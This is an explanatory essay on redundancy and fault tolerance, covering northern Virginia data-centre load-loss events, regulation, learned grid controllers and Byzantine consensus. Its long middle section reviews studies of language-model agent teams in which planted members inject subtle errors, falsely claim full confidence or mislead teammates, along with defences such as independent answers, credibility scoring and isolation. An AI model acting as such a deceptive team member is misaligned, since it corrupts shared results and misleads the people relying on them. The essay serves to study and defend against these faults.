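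On 22 July 2026, a conductor came loose on another 230 kV line in northern Virginia, probably because of badly tightened bolts. Data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. That raised the voltage, which about a minute later caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect, according to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states. PJM puts the overall drop in demand at about 3,800 MW, its largest ever and about two and a half times the 2024 loss. The second wave was a true cascade and resembled the Spanish one, except that customers rather than generators disconnected as the voltage rose.

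This cascade stopped after two steps. Wharton (2026) reports in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* that PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the utility Dominion says that the data centres returned within half an hour. Automatic equipment and operators brought the voltage down, and PJM's grid is so large that 3,800 MW was less than 4% of its load. That size provides a buffer, but less of one as data centres grow.

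In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, says equipment trips together because companies used the same reference designs from campus to campus. Data centre owners have good reason to choose cautious settings, because moving to batteries costs almost nothing and a crashed server room costs a great deal, but the grid bears the consequences. Savalia would scrap the counters that lock a site off the grid for hours, and he wants utilities to publish the timing of their reconnection attempts so that data centres can allow for it. Both proposals look cheap compared with the alternatives. His other suggestions, such as letting a disturbance travel further into the building before the batteries take over, may require new designs that take years.

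### What the rules now require

Regulators have moved quickly since, but most of the new rules concern information. On 4 May 2026, NERC issued *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), its strongest type of alert, about large computing loads. Grid companies had to answer 33 questions by 3 August. They face no penalty for not carrying out the seven recommended actions, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

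In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. The draft standards passed their final industry ballot by mid-October. They would cover computing sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kV or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

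In August, PJM said that NERC's first standards would cover connection requirements and data for computer models of the grid. They would not set how deep or how long a voltage dip a data centre must withstand before it may disconnect. Data centres disconnecting during such dips was the problem in both Virginia events. PJM expects NERC to add this requirement in 2027. Texas has had one in force since 1 August 2026.

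Better data on data centres' equipment will help in the meantime. Where planners in Texas doubt a data centre's settings, the state's grid operator tells them to assume that it will disconnect and stay disconnected whenever the voltage drops below 75% of its normal level for 20 milliseconds. All the dips in July 2024 were deeper and longer than that. The assumption makes planners keep a larger safety margin than they may need, and it gives data centres a reason to disclose what their equipment can withstand.

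### Learned controllers

The relays, counters and dispatch programs in these events all followed rules that people had written, but their combined behaviour still surprised the experts. Bialek writes that engineers understand a single inverter (the electronics that connect a solar or wind plant to the grid) quite well, but not the effects of thousands working in parallel. Controllers that learn their own rules would make such combined effects harder to predict.

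Grid operators already use machine learning to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. The best-known tests of using it to control a grid are a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, which the French grid operator RTE started in 2019. Contestants train a program to keep a simulated grid running, largely by changing how lines connect at substations. This redirects power away from overloaded lines and is usually much cheaper than paying plants to change their output. It is an attractive way to carry more power on the same lines, which means running them closer to their limits.

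In one part of the 2020 competition, an opponent program disconnected lines without warning. The best contestants often kept the grid running through these attacks. In 2021, Alexander Pan and colleagues trained an attacking program against several competition winners and found that the winners were vulnerable to it, and that training a controller against such an attacker made it more robust. Random line failures are therefore a weaker test of a controller than failures timed to do the most damage.

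An operator can limit the danger by running every action a learned controller proposes through a conventional N-1 check first. The check would catch an action that leaves a line overloaded after one failure. It would not have caught what happened in Spain, for the reasons Albustami and Taha give. The learned controller probably wouldn't have either, because the simulated grid in the competitions advances in five-minute steps and the Iberian grid collapsed in a minute and a half.

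## Teams of language-model agents with one faulty member

Agents built on language models exchange text, whereas the relays and controllers in a power grid work from measurements. One agent may search the web, another may use the results to write a program, and a third may test the program. A wrong statement usually looks much like a right one, so the next agent can build on it without any sign of an error.

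### One wrong number in three layouts

A team has to settle who does which part of a task and who reads whose results. Researchers mostly compare three layouts:

- In a *chain*, each agent works on the previous agent's output and passes its own result on.
- In a *hierarchy*, a lead agent hands out the parts, collects the results and decides on the answer. The lead is the coordinator.
- In an *open discussion*, agents read one another's answers over several rounds, revise their own, and usually vote at the end.

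In a hypothetical example, a team of agents has to judge whether a company can repay a €15 million debt. The accounts show a yearly profit of €3 million, but the agent that reads them reports €30 million.

In a chain, the next agent divides the debt by the profit and finds that half a year's profit would cover it, when it would really take five years' profit. A third agent writes a favourable report and a fourth checks it. The checker finds the arithmetic correct and approves the report, unless it reads the accounts itself.

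In a hierarchy, whether an agent's mistake is caught depends on how the lead agent divides the work. If one agent reads the accounts and another studies the market, the lead receives only one profit figure and will probably use it. If two agents read the accounts and one misreads them, the lead receives two different figures, which shows that at least one is wrong. A mistake by the lead is harder to catch, because if it sends every agent the wrong year's accounts, their answers will agree.

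In an open discussion, three agents that have each read the accounts can outvote the wrong figure. But if only one of them read the accounts and the others took the number from its message, all three votes for €30 million depend on a single reading. In every layout, the team's best protection is a second agent that has read the original document.

### The first experiments with a faulty agent

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared the three layouts using six existing systems of two to five agents each, with two systems for each layout. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both long out of date. Their tasks were to write short programs, answer trick arithmetic questions, translate ambiguous sentences and judge which of two chatbot answers was better.

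One agent in each team was faulty. In some runs, the researchers rewrote its instructions so that it added subtle errors. In others, a program intercepted its messages and replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones.

On a scale of 0 to 100, the average score fell by 5.5 points in the hierarchies, 10.5 in the discussions and 23.7 in the chains. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, but still ranks them as the most resilient. Programming scores fell the most, by 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for judging answers and 4.7 for translation. One wrong line can make a whole program fail its tests, which is far more harm than one odd word does to a translation.

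Logic errors did more damage than syntax errors, which other agents noticed more easily. Agents also trusted comments more than code. In one case, an agent found a bug, got the same code back with a comment that the bug had been fixed, and approved it. A faulty agent did more damage if it assigned the work. In one five-agent chain, the programming score was 26.8 with a faulty programmer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager.

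Some teams did better with a fault than without one. After one agent made an obvious mistake, another asked it for a correction, and the first agent then fixed both that mistake and an older one that nobody had noticed.

Huang and colleagues recommended hierarchies based on these results, but their explanation has little to do with having a lead. The lead in their hierarchies always saw several agents' answers to the same question, whereas only one agent wrote the program in the chains. The experiment therefore changed both the layout and the number of separate attempts, and the separate attempts may explain most of the hierarchies' advantage.

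### Agents that fail at random

A team can also lose members to ordinary breakdowns. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, simulated this by giving every agent the same probability *p* of producing a random answer in each round. The agents first answered alone, then discussed for two rounds and voted. The researchers measured a team's resilience as

*R* = (1 / *F*(0)) × ∫₀¹ *F*(*p*) d*p*

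Here *F*(*p*) is the team's accuracy when agents fail with probability *p*. A team that kept its full accuracy at every failure rate would score 1, and one whose accuracy fell in a straight line to zero would score 0.5.

In the first experiment, 30 teams of agents with randomly chosen links between them were asked for legal chess moves. The teams were far more accurate than a single agent with the same failure rate, and resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. Adding agents requires more model calls, and adding links gives agents more text to read.

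The researchers then trained a model to choose the links and used another to improve each agent's instructions. On hard mathematics problems, a team of 10 agents with 10 links scored 0.813, and a team of 20 agents with 60 links scored only 0.04 higher, at 0.853. A team of 10 agents with improved instructions but 10 randomly placed links scored 0.785, so choosing the links added 0.028, compared with 0.04 from enlarging the team.

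In one example, the trained model gave every agent the same number of links, while a competing method concentrated the links on one agent and left others unconnected. The competing method scored only 0.490 with 10 agents and 10 links. It also didn't improve the agents' instructions, so the layout can't explain the whole difference in scores.

Random answers are a fairly mild fault because they rarely agree with one another. If five agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right 94% of the time. If all five run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, no better than a single agent. *ResMAS* made agents fail independently, so its scores are weak evidence about a flaw that the whole team shares.

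### Lost and damaged messages

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) studied teams in which the agents were sound but the messages between them were faulty. The researchers gave the teams 100 tasks, such as shopping online, administering a website, fixing software and doing office work. They ran the teams on three models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, and inserted nearly 16,000 faults. Some messages disappeared or arrived too late, and others had missing parts, altered content or old information.

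The names of their layouts can be misleading. In the "sequential" layout, a planner instructs a worker, a verifier checks the worker's evidence, and another agent decides. The "flat" layout is the same chain, except that the worker's evidence also goes directly to the deciding agent, so it isn't an open discussion. The "hierarchical" layout has a supervisor and a single worker.

When a fault was present, teams with the extra line completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for the plain chain and 3.2% for the hierarchy. The test favoured the extra line because five of the six kinds of fault affected the worker's final handover of evidence, and the extra line carried a copy from before the damage. The table shows how many percentage points the extra line added to the success rate, depending on where the fault occurred.

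| Fault | Gain over the chain | Gain over the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence lost at the final handover | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| Evidence altered at the final handover | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Request to the worker lost | 0.5 at most | 0.5 at most |
| Result from a tool or website lost | 0.7 at most | 0.7 at most |

The extra line starts at the worker, so it helps only after the worker has gathered the evidence. If the worker never receives the request, it has no evidence to send over either line.

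Looking up information again can make up for the lack of a second communication line. On the website administration tasks, agents often looked up tables several times. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues examined 110 runs of the chain and the hierarchy in which the first result was lost. The agents received a later table in 82 runs and completed the task in 74 of those. They failed in all 28 runs without a later table. When the result was lost at the final handover, no further lookup followed and every run failed.

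Changing the model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5% of the failed runs, while adding the extra line rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. The three models were all fairly small or cheap, so a stronger one might do better by detecting the missing evidence and requesting it again.

The most worrying failures were silent, meaning they showed no immediate sign. The team always noticed when the final evidence failed to arrive, but when it arrived with parts missing, 76.2% of the resulting failures were silent. The extra line removed many of the obvious failures but few of the silent ones, so silent failures made up 52% of those that remained, compared with about 18% in the other layouts. Some of these teams had the right answer and failed only because the task also required evidence for it.

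The study seems to contradict the 2024 result, since the hierarchy went from the most resilient layout to joint last. This is probably because the supervisor had only one worker, and so couldn't compare several answers as the leads in Huang and colleagues' tests could. A team's layout is therefore a poor guide to its resilience unless it also shows who can get the same information independently.

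### Right answers with six of seven members faulty

A well-known theorem holds that a group can reach reliable agreement only if fewer than a third of its members have Byzantine faults. Zheng, Chen and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (November 2025) that teams of language-model agents kept answering correctly when six of their seven members were "malicious".

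Six of the agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and the seventh ran on the stronger GPT-4o-mini. All seven had the same instructions to be helpful, so none was told to lie, and the researchers counted the weaker model's mistakes as the malicious behaviour. They chose twenty questions that the stronger model usually answered well and the weaker one often answered badly. Ten were school mathematics problems, and ten were harmless questions that sound dangerous but should be answered, such as how to kill someone in a video game.

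| Links between the members | Mathematics: members right at first | Mathematics: team right | Safety: members right at first | Safety: team right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | 63% | 90% | 27% | 80% |
| Chain | 63% | 70% | 23% | 20% |
| Tree | 67% | 70% | 33% | 30% |
| Star with the strong agent at the centre | 64% | 90% | 34% | 90% |
| Star with a weak agent at the centre | 71% | 80% | 23% | 10% |

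On the mathematics problems, an average of more than four of the seven members were right before they exchanged any messages. A simple vote might have done nearly as well, so the result is weak evidence that the team can withstand a faulty majority.

The safety questions are a better test, because only about two members in seven were right at first. A correct minority could persuade the others if its answers reached them. The team answered nine of the ten questions correctly with the strong agent at the centre of a star layout, and only one with a weak agent there. With so few questions, smaller differences between layouts could be due to chance.

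None of this contradicts the theorem, because the good results are against one kind of mistake and the theorem's guarantee covers every possible behaviour, including members who tell different lies to different teammates. The theorem also requires the honest members to agree with one another, which is automatic when a team has only one honest member.

The members in the theorem also have only one another's messages to go on, whereas an agent that can solve the problem itself can check the others' answers. If six people tell a seventh that 17 × 24 is 418, the seventh can multiply, get 408 and reject all six answers. But if they say that a train leaves at 9:40 and the seventh can't see a timetable, their agreement is the only evidence.

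Zheng and colleagues then designed a system in which agents adopt the answers of more confident neighbours. One version used the agents' self-reported confidence scores. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested what happens when agents misreport these scores. Three of their seven agents gave wrong answers and claimed complete confidence. The other four ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and had each solved every problem in a set from a mathematics competition. After discussion, those four were right only 10% of the time.

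The researchers replaced the reported scores with a rule under which each agent scores the answers it receives, drops up to three of the lowest-scoring ones that rank below its own, and then revises its answer. With this rule, the four strong agents stayed right 93% of the time. A plain vote before any discussion would have been right every time, since four correct agents out of seven are a majority. Discussion could therefore only reduce accuracy in this case, and the new rule limited the loss.

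In another test, with smaller models and a different mathematics competition, one adversary in a team of seven was enough to make the team's vote wrong on every problem under the rule that trusted reported confidence. With the agents' own scoring, the vote was right on 77% to 83% of the problems.

The six-of-seven result would probably not hold on tasks that no member can check alone. Lee and colleagues say that their method depends on the agents' ability to recognise a correct answer, and an overconfident agent may, they say, discard good answers from its neighbours. If only one member has read a document, the others can judge whether that member's summary is plausible, but a plausible summary may be false.

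A team can often check one member's account of a document by having a second member read it too, though this repeats some of the work. It can't check a forecast this way, or a measurement of something that has since changed. Some other tasks are hard to do but easy to check, such as writing a program for which good tests exist. For these tasks, one reliable checker may be enough, however many of the other members are faulty, as long as the checker's verdict is final.

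### What coordination saves and what checking costs

Suppose eight agents exchange results. If each sends its result to every other agent, a round takes 8 × 7 = 56 messages. If one agent leads, the other seven report to it and it replies to each, which takes 14 messages. If they all write to a shared memory, eight entries are enough. With *n* agents, the numbers are *n*(*n* − 1), 2(*n* − 1) and *n*. Agents still have to read what they receive, but a lead can shorten it, and a shared memory lets them look up only what they need.

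Both savings make the agents depend on a shared source. A lead that misreads one result can pass the mistake to everyone, and the whole team can read a wrong entry in the shared memory at once. Fewer agents also see the original results, so fewer can object.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. It used nine models, the strongest of which were from 2025, and gave teams and single agents the same total number of working steps. The table shows each team's overhead and change in success rate relative to a single agent.

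| Team | Overhead | Financial analysis | Planning in a crafting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents, results joined without comparison | 58% | +57% | −70% |
| Open discussion | 263% | +75% | −42% |
| Hierarchy | 285% | +81% | −50% |
| Hierarchy with some discussion | 515% | +73% | −39% |

Financial analysis suits a team because agents can search different sources at the same time. On this task, the hierarchy scored 0.631 on average, compared with 0.349 for a single agent. The crafting game consists of short sequences in which each step depends on the last. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and finished. A team divided the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting was necessary, and spent much of its budget on messages.

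Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of separate agents but only 4.4-fold in hierarchies, where the lead checks results before combining them. These figures estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work their coordination failures caused. The teams failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent, so if a single agent failed 40 tasks out of 100, a team would fail about 44 to 52. The lower figure for hierarchies still supports having a lead check results, but the gap in final results is modest.

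Adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Today's models are stronger, so one agent is now the better choice for more of these tasks. But people also give agents harder work than they did in 2025, which may favour teams.

Larger teams cost more in total even where each agent becomes more efficient. In tests on building applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent, but total use kept rising beyond that size. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers usually charge by the token. Someone paying the whole bill may therefore do better with a team smaller than eight, unless the larger team finishes sooner or does better work.

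The method in which agents score one another's answers needs *n*(1 + 2*T*) model calls, where *n* is the number of agents and *T* is the number of rounds. Seven agents and six rounds therefore need 91 calls, compared with seven for a vote without discussion. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, with one adversary in the team and every agent linked to every other, the team's vote was right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for one of its stronger members working alone. That six-point gain may justify 91 calls for an important decision, but probably not for routine work.

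A team can reduce the work of checking by doing it in two stages. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues had a program test whether the evidence in a message was complete and consistent, and fetched the evidence again only if the test failed. In the chain, this used 15.4% fewer web requests on fault-free runs than fetching the evidence again every time, and the success rate was the same. The saving depends on a test that takes little computation, which is easier to write for a form with missing fields than for an argument with a hidden mistake.

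### Designing a team that can survive a bad member

Having members answer independently before they confer preserves evidence that discussion might destroy. A program can compare the first answers with the final ones and alert a person if a large majority has changed its answer. This adds little time because the agents can work in parallel, although each answer costs money. Members are less likely to make the same errors if they use different models or sources.

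Telling agents to question what they receive can also help. In a three-agent chain, Huang and colleagues saw the programming score fall from 76.2 to 43.3 when the programmer had faulty instructions. The score rose to 70.7 when they told the agents to challenge one another's work, and to 74.4 when they instead added an inspector that read and corrected every message. With both measures it reached 75.0, recovering 96% of the loss. However, all the agents then depend on the inspector, and a faulty one could damage every message.

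Another approach is to give more weight to members with a good record. In the system that Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, propose, every agent has a credibility score that changes after each question:

new score = old score × (1 + *η* × contribution × reward)

The reward runs from −1 for a misleading team answer to 1 for a good one. The contribution measures how much the agent influenced that answer, and *η* sets how fast scores change. The researchers tested teams with two honest members and three members that deliberately added subtle errors, using small models that are now old. On school mathematics problems, weighting the members raised one team's accuracy from 65% to 75.5%. Most of the reported gains were between 5 and 26 percentage points, but one team did 7 points worse.

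The method needs a judge to assess the answers, and Ebrahimi and colleagues used a stronger model from outside the team. Without a reliable judge, the scores may reward persuasiveness. A good record can also protect a member that has recently gone wrong. If each bad answer cuts an agent's score by 10%, an agent that has earned 0.9 has to give six bad answers before its score falls below 0.5. A rule that lowered scores faster would catch it sooner but would also punish honest members for bad luck.

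*Isolation* limits what a faulty member can reach. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, argue that a message from one agent should count as a limited contribution, not an instruction that others must follow. They also suggest that dividing shared memory and restricting each agent's powers may be more robust than filtering what agents write. In the debt example, the agent that reads the accounts could write to its own page but not alter the market study or approve the loan. Isolation does not correct the profit figure, and it slows the sharing of useful information.

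A *checkpoint* is a saved state of the work that the team can return to. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the team saves its work after every fifth step, and an error enters at step 7. If nobody notices until the end, the versions saved at steps 10 and 15 also contain the error. The team has to find out when the error began, go back to step 5 and repeat 15 steps. If it checks the work before each save and finds the error at step 10, it repeats only five, so the checks matter more than the number of saved versions. Jing and colleagues warn that returning to an earlier state is much harder once agents share memory, because other members may already have used the bad entry. Returning to a checkpoint also can't undo a payment or an email that has already been sent.

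Repairs have to suit the fault. In 106 failed runs studied by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, resending lost requests and removing duplicates rescued 68%, while checking the evidence and fetching it again rescued the other 32%. No run responded to both repairs. A repair also needs a route that the fault has not reached. In the plain chain, fetching the evidence again rescued all 18 test runs when only the first delivery was corrupt, but none when the same fault also corrupted the new delivery. In that case the extra line rescued all 18, but it rescued none once the fault had reached it too.

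### How closely test teams resemble working ones

Most of the experiments on faulty members used two to twenty agents that answered short questions with known answers, and a wrong answer had no consequences outside the test. Jing and colleagues give Codex and Claude Code as examples of working agents, which read files, use tools and change real systems over long periods, and may delete a file that others need. The tests on message faults were closer to this kind of work because their teams used websites and repaired real software, but each team had only a few agents in a fixed layout.

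Test questions are also unusually easy to check. Several members can often solve them alone, which probably makes teams look better at rejecting errors than they would be when only one member knows a fact. The tests are too harsh in other ways. Some put errors into every message from the faulty agent, and many leave out the automatic tests and human reviews that a software company would normally use.

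These experiments measure what happens after a fault and give almost no information about how often faults occur. The 53% success rate with the extra line applies to runs in which the researchers had deliberately damaged a message. Whether the extra line is worth adding depends on how often such faults happen in practice, as with the wide spacing at Dedinsky's junction. An operator can estimate the rate from its own logs, but silent failures won't appear there. To find those, the operator would have to redo a random sample of finished tasks from the original sources.

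## Methods for deciding how much slack to keep

The cost equation in the first section gives the best margin only if the operator knows how often parts fail and how much harm follows, and few operators know both. Engineers have methods that need less information, but each replaces the missing numbers with an assumption, and the buffer fails if that assumption is wrong.

### A budget for bad luck

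The most cautious plan assumes every uncertain quantity takes its worst value at once, which is safe but sacrifices a lot of performance. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim offered a compromise in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). The planner picks a number Γ (gamma), and the plan must work if any Γ or fewer of its inputs go wrong at once.

Suppose a plan contains an amount *x*ⱼ of each activity *j*. A unit of the activity normally uses *a*ⱼ of some resource, but may use up to *d*ⱼ more, and the total available is *b*. For whole values of Γ, the plan must satisfy

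Σ *a*ⱼ*x*ⱼ + (the sum of the Γ largest values of *d*ⱼ*x*ⱼ) ≤ *b*

Setting the uncertainty budget Γ to zero ignores the uncertainty, while setting it to the number of inputs protects against the worst case. The N-1 rule resembles setting Γ to one. A *k*-robust warehouse plan instead tolerates delays to every robot, but only up to *k* time steps each.

In one example, Bertsimas and Sim chose the most valuable load from 200 items under a weight limit, where each item's weight could differ from its estimate by up to 10%.

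| Γ (rounded) | Value given up | Chance of exceeding the limit, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.6% | 18% |
| 37 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 59 | 2.4% | 0.002% |
| 200 | 5.5% | 0 |

A budget of 37 removes nearly all the risk and gives up less than a third as much value as full protection, because 200 separate errors mostly cancel out. The probabilities in the table depend on the errors being independent and equally likely to be too high or too low.

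A smaller, invented example shows how much this matters. A robot has ten deliveries to make, and each is equally likely to take 8 or 12 minutes. Every minute reserved beyond the expected 100 costs €1, and missing the deadline costs €50. In the last two columns, a shared condition, such as whether the floor is wet, makes all ten deliveries slow or all ten fast.

| Γ | Minutes reserved | Chance of missing the deadline, independent delays | Expected cost | Chance of missing the deadline, shared delays | Expected cost |
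|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 38% | €19 | 50% | €25 |
| 3 | 106 | 17% | €15 | 50% | €31 |
| 6 | 112 | 1% | €13 | 50% | €37 |
| 10 | 120 | 0 | €20 | 0 | €20 |

Of these four buffers, 12 extra minutes is the cheapest if the delays are independent. If they have a common cause, it is the most expensive, because a medium-sized buffer then costs money every day without preventing anything. A planner who knows about the wet floor can treat it as a single input that affects all ten deliveries. The method also needs realistic ranges. No value of Γ covers a robot that breaks down permanently, because it will take far more than 12 minutes.

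### Agreeing when a member sends false messages

A budget of this kind does not protect against a component that sends "go" to one neighbour and "stop" to another. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows that a group using ordinary unsigned messages needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* faults of this type, called Byzantine faults. That is four members for one fault and seven for two.

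Their standard of success has two parts. All the sound members must act on the same instruction, and if the sender is sound, it must be the instruction that the sender gave. Three members can't meet this standard when one is faulty. Take a dispatcher and two robots, A and B, that compare what they heard:

- In the first case, the dispatcher is sound and tells both robots to go. B is faulty and tells A that it heard "stop".
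- In the second case, the dispatcher is faulty. It tells A to go and B to stop, and B truthfully tells A that it heard "stop".

Robot A receives identical messages in both cases. It must go in the first case because a sound dispatcher told it to, so it will also go in the second. By the same reasoning, B must obey whatever the dispatcher tells it, so B stops in the second case, and two sound robots have acted on different instructions.

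Adding a third robot, C, solves the problem. Each robot sends the others the order it received and follows the majority of the three reports. If the dispatcher works correctly and orders "go", but C misreports it, A has two reports of "go" and one of "stop", so it goes. If the dispatcher is faulty, all three robots work correctly and have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. Three members cannot tolerate one fault, so 3*f* members cannot tolerate *f* faults. If they could, three members could tolerate one fault by each simulating *f* members of the larger group.

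Tolerating faulty members takes extra messages as well as extra members. In the original procedure, members pass on what others say they heard, for *f* + 1 rounds in all. If each message is sent separately, a single instruction takes 9 messages with four members, 156 with seven and 3,609 with ten. Lamport and colleagues noted that members could combine messages, and later protocols use far fewer.

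If messages carry signatures that nobody can forge, three members are enough to withstand one fault. In the first case, B can no longer invent a "stop" from the dispatcher. In the second, A and B show each other the contradictory instructions, both signed by the dispatcher, and each falls back on a default they agreed beforehand, such as stopping. With more members, the same method works for any number of faults. But members must still be able to tell when a message is missing, which requires a known maximum delivery time and clocks that roughly agree. Otherwise they can't distinguish a silent member from a slow one.

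With or without signatures, the algorithms guarantee only that sound members use the same value, which may still be wrong. Seven agents can agree that a company earned €30 million when it earned €3 million. Lamport and colleagues recommended using several separate sources for important inputs, such as more than one radar. The bound also depends only on how many members are faulty, not on why. Seven members can tolerate two faults, but if they all run the same program, one bug may make all seven faulty.

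### Leaving out the extreme reports

Agents that share a measurement often need only a reasonable common value. Suppose five sensors report 10, 11, 12, 13 and 1,000. The average is 209.2, far from any plausible reading. If the agents drop the highest and lowest reports, the other three average 12.

Dropping the highest and lowest reports before averaging takes almost no computing, but it probably discards a sound reading along with a faulty one. It also fails if there are more faults than expected. If two sensors report 1,000 and the others report 10, 11 and 12, dropping one report at each end leaves an average of 341. Sometimes the extreme report is the right one. When a fire starts in a warehouse, the nearest heat sensor will disagree with all the others, and a trimmed average will leave out its reading until the fire spreads. Trimming therefore suits quantities that should be about the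 same everywhere, but alarms need a different rule.

In a large fleet, each agent may hear from only a few neighbours. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) studied a method for such networks in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*. At each step, an agent ignores up to *F* of its neighbours' values above its own, starting with the highest, and up to *F* of those below, starting with the lowest. It then averages the rest with its own value. No agent needs to know the network's layout or which neighbours are faulty.

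Whether the agents ever agree depends on who is linked to whom. In one example, eight agents form two groups of four, and each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to two agents in the other. One group starts at 10 and the other at 20. With *F* = 2, each agent ignores the two values that differ from its own, so the groups never agree, even though no agent is faulty. With *F* = 1, the same network reaches agreement and withstands one faulty agent that sends everyone the same value. Setting *F* higher as a precaution can therefore stop a system that would otherwise work.

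LeBlanc and colleagues introduced a condition that rules out such isolated groups. A network is *r-robust* if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with *r* or more neighbours outside it. Agreement is certain if the network is (2*F* + 1)-robust, no agent has more than *F* faulty neighbours, and each faulty agent sends the same value to all its neighbours. If an agent has 2*F* + 1 neighbours with lower values outside its group and ignores *F* of them, *F* + 1 remain, and at least one of those is sound.

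The requirement is stricter when faulty agents can tell different neighbours different things. If every agent is linked to every other, tolerating *F* such agents requires 3*F* + 1 members, as in the dispatcher problem. If faulty agents can only broadcast one value to everybody, 2*F* + 1 members are enough. A shared radio channel that carries the same message to all can therefore reduce the number of members needed, but all the agents then depend on that channel.

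The drawback of keeping slack lies mainly in the links. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) points out that links take up bandwidth and energy and may exceed the agents' radio range. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) treats the demanding robustness condition as a tradeoff for a rule that agents can compute easily. Building a robust network is easier than checking an existing one, which becomes impractical as the network grows. Starting with five fully linked agents, a designer can connect each new agent to any three existing ones, and the network stays 3-robust. Twenty agents then need 55 links, compared with 190 if all were linked.

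A faulty agent keeps some influence even in a robust network. In LeBlanc and colleagues' simulation, it could not push the other agents outside the range of their starting values, but it could steer them to any value within that range. This influence is harmless if the working sensors' readings differ by one degree, but dangerous if they differ by fifty.

### When backups fail together

All these methods assume a limit on the number of faults, so they depend on faults not arriving in groups. Suppose a system has three backups that each fail 1% of the time, and any one of them is enough. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.01³ of the time, or once in a million. But if a tenth of each backup's failures come from a cause that disables all three, that cause alone makes them fail together 0.1 × 0.01 of the time, or once in a thousand.

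With *n* backups, a failure rate *q* and a shared fraction *β*, the chance that all of them fail is

((1 − *β*)*q*)ⁿ + *βq*

| Backups | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding backups beyond the second barely reduces the risk. Halving the fraction of failures that the components share would halve the risk, which no number of extra backups could do.

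Nuclear engineers call this the beta factor model. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook from the American nuclear regulator, recommends it mainly where data are scarce, because it ignores causes that disable only some of the backups. According to the handbook, similar parts can fail together because they share working conditions, surroundings, a design or manufacturer, or maintenance. In a preliminary review of 341 shared-cause failures between 1989 and 2021, only about a tenth involved similar equipment in different reactor units. NRC therefore tells its analysts to multiply the usual shared-failure figures by 0.1 when the backups are in separate units. If separation lowered *β* from 0.1 to 0.01 in the example, three backups would all fail about one time in 10,000.

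Backups that look different can still share a weak part. At the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, some emergency water pumps have electric motors and others steam turbines, so that a power failure can't stop them all. In 1998 pumps of both types failed because of their packing, the material that seals the shaft.

For a software bug, *β* is close to one if all the backups run the same program, since the input that crashes the first will crash the rest. Spare copies protect against broken hardware and lost power, but hardly at all against a mistake in the code.

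*Staged updates* reduce the risk from new mistakes. An operator with 1,000 robots might install new software on 10 of them, wait a day, and then install it on the rest. If the software fails within the day, the operator loses 10 robots instead of 1,000. Staging doesn't help if the fault appears only under conditions that come later, as with Knight Capital's flag. The wait also leaves known faults unrepaired for longer, which is a serious drawback when attackers already know about them. In the meantime, the old and new versions have to work together.

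### Different programs, similar mistakes

Another way to lower *β* is *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program and the output is chosen by vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. They collected 27 versions from programmers who worked without contact with one another. The versions were very reliable individually, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict.

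According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), programmers with similar training, languages and reference books tend to misread a specification in the same way, and an ambiguous specification can mislead all of them. The paper also cites later work by Les Hatton, who found that several versions can still be usefully more reliable than one. The 1986 result therefore counts against multiplying the versions' failure rates together, but not against using diverse versions.

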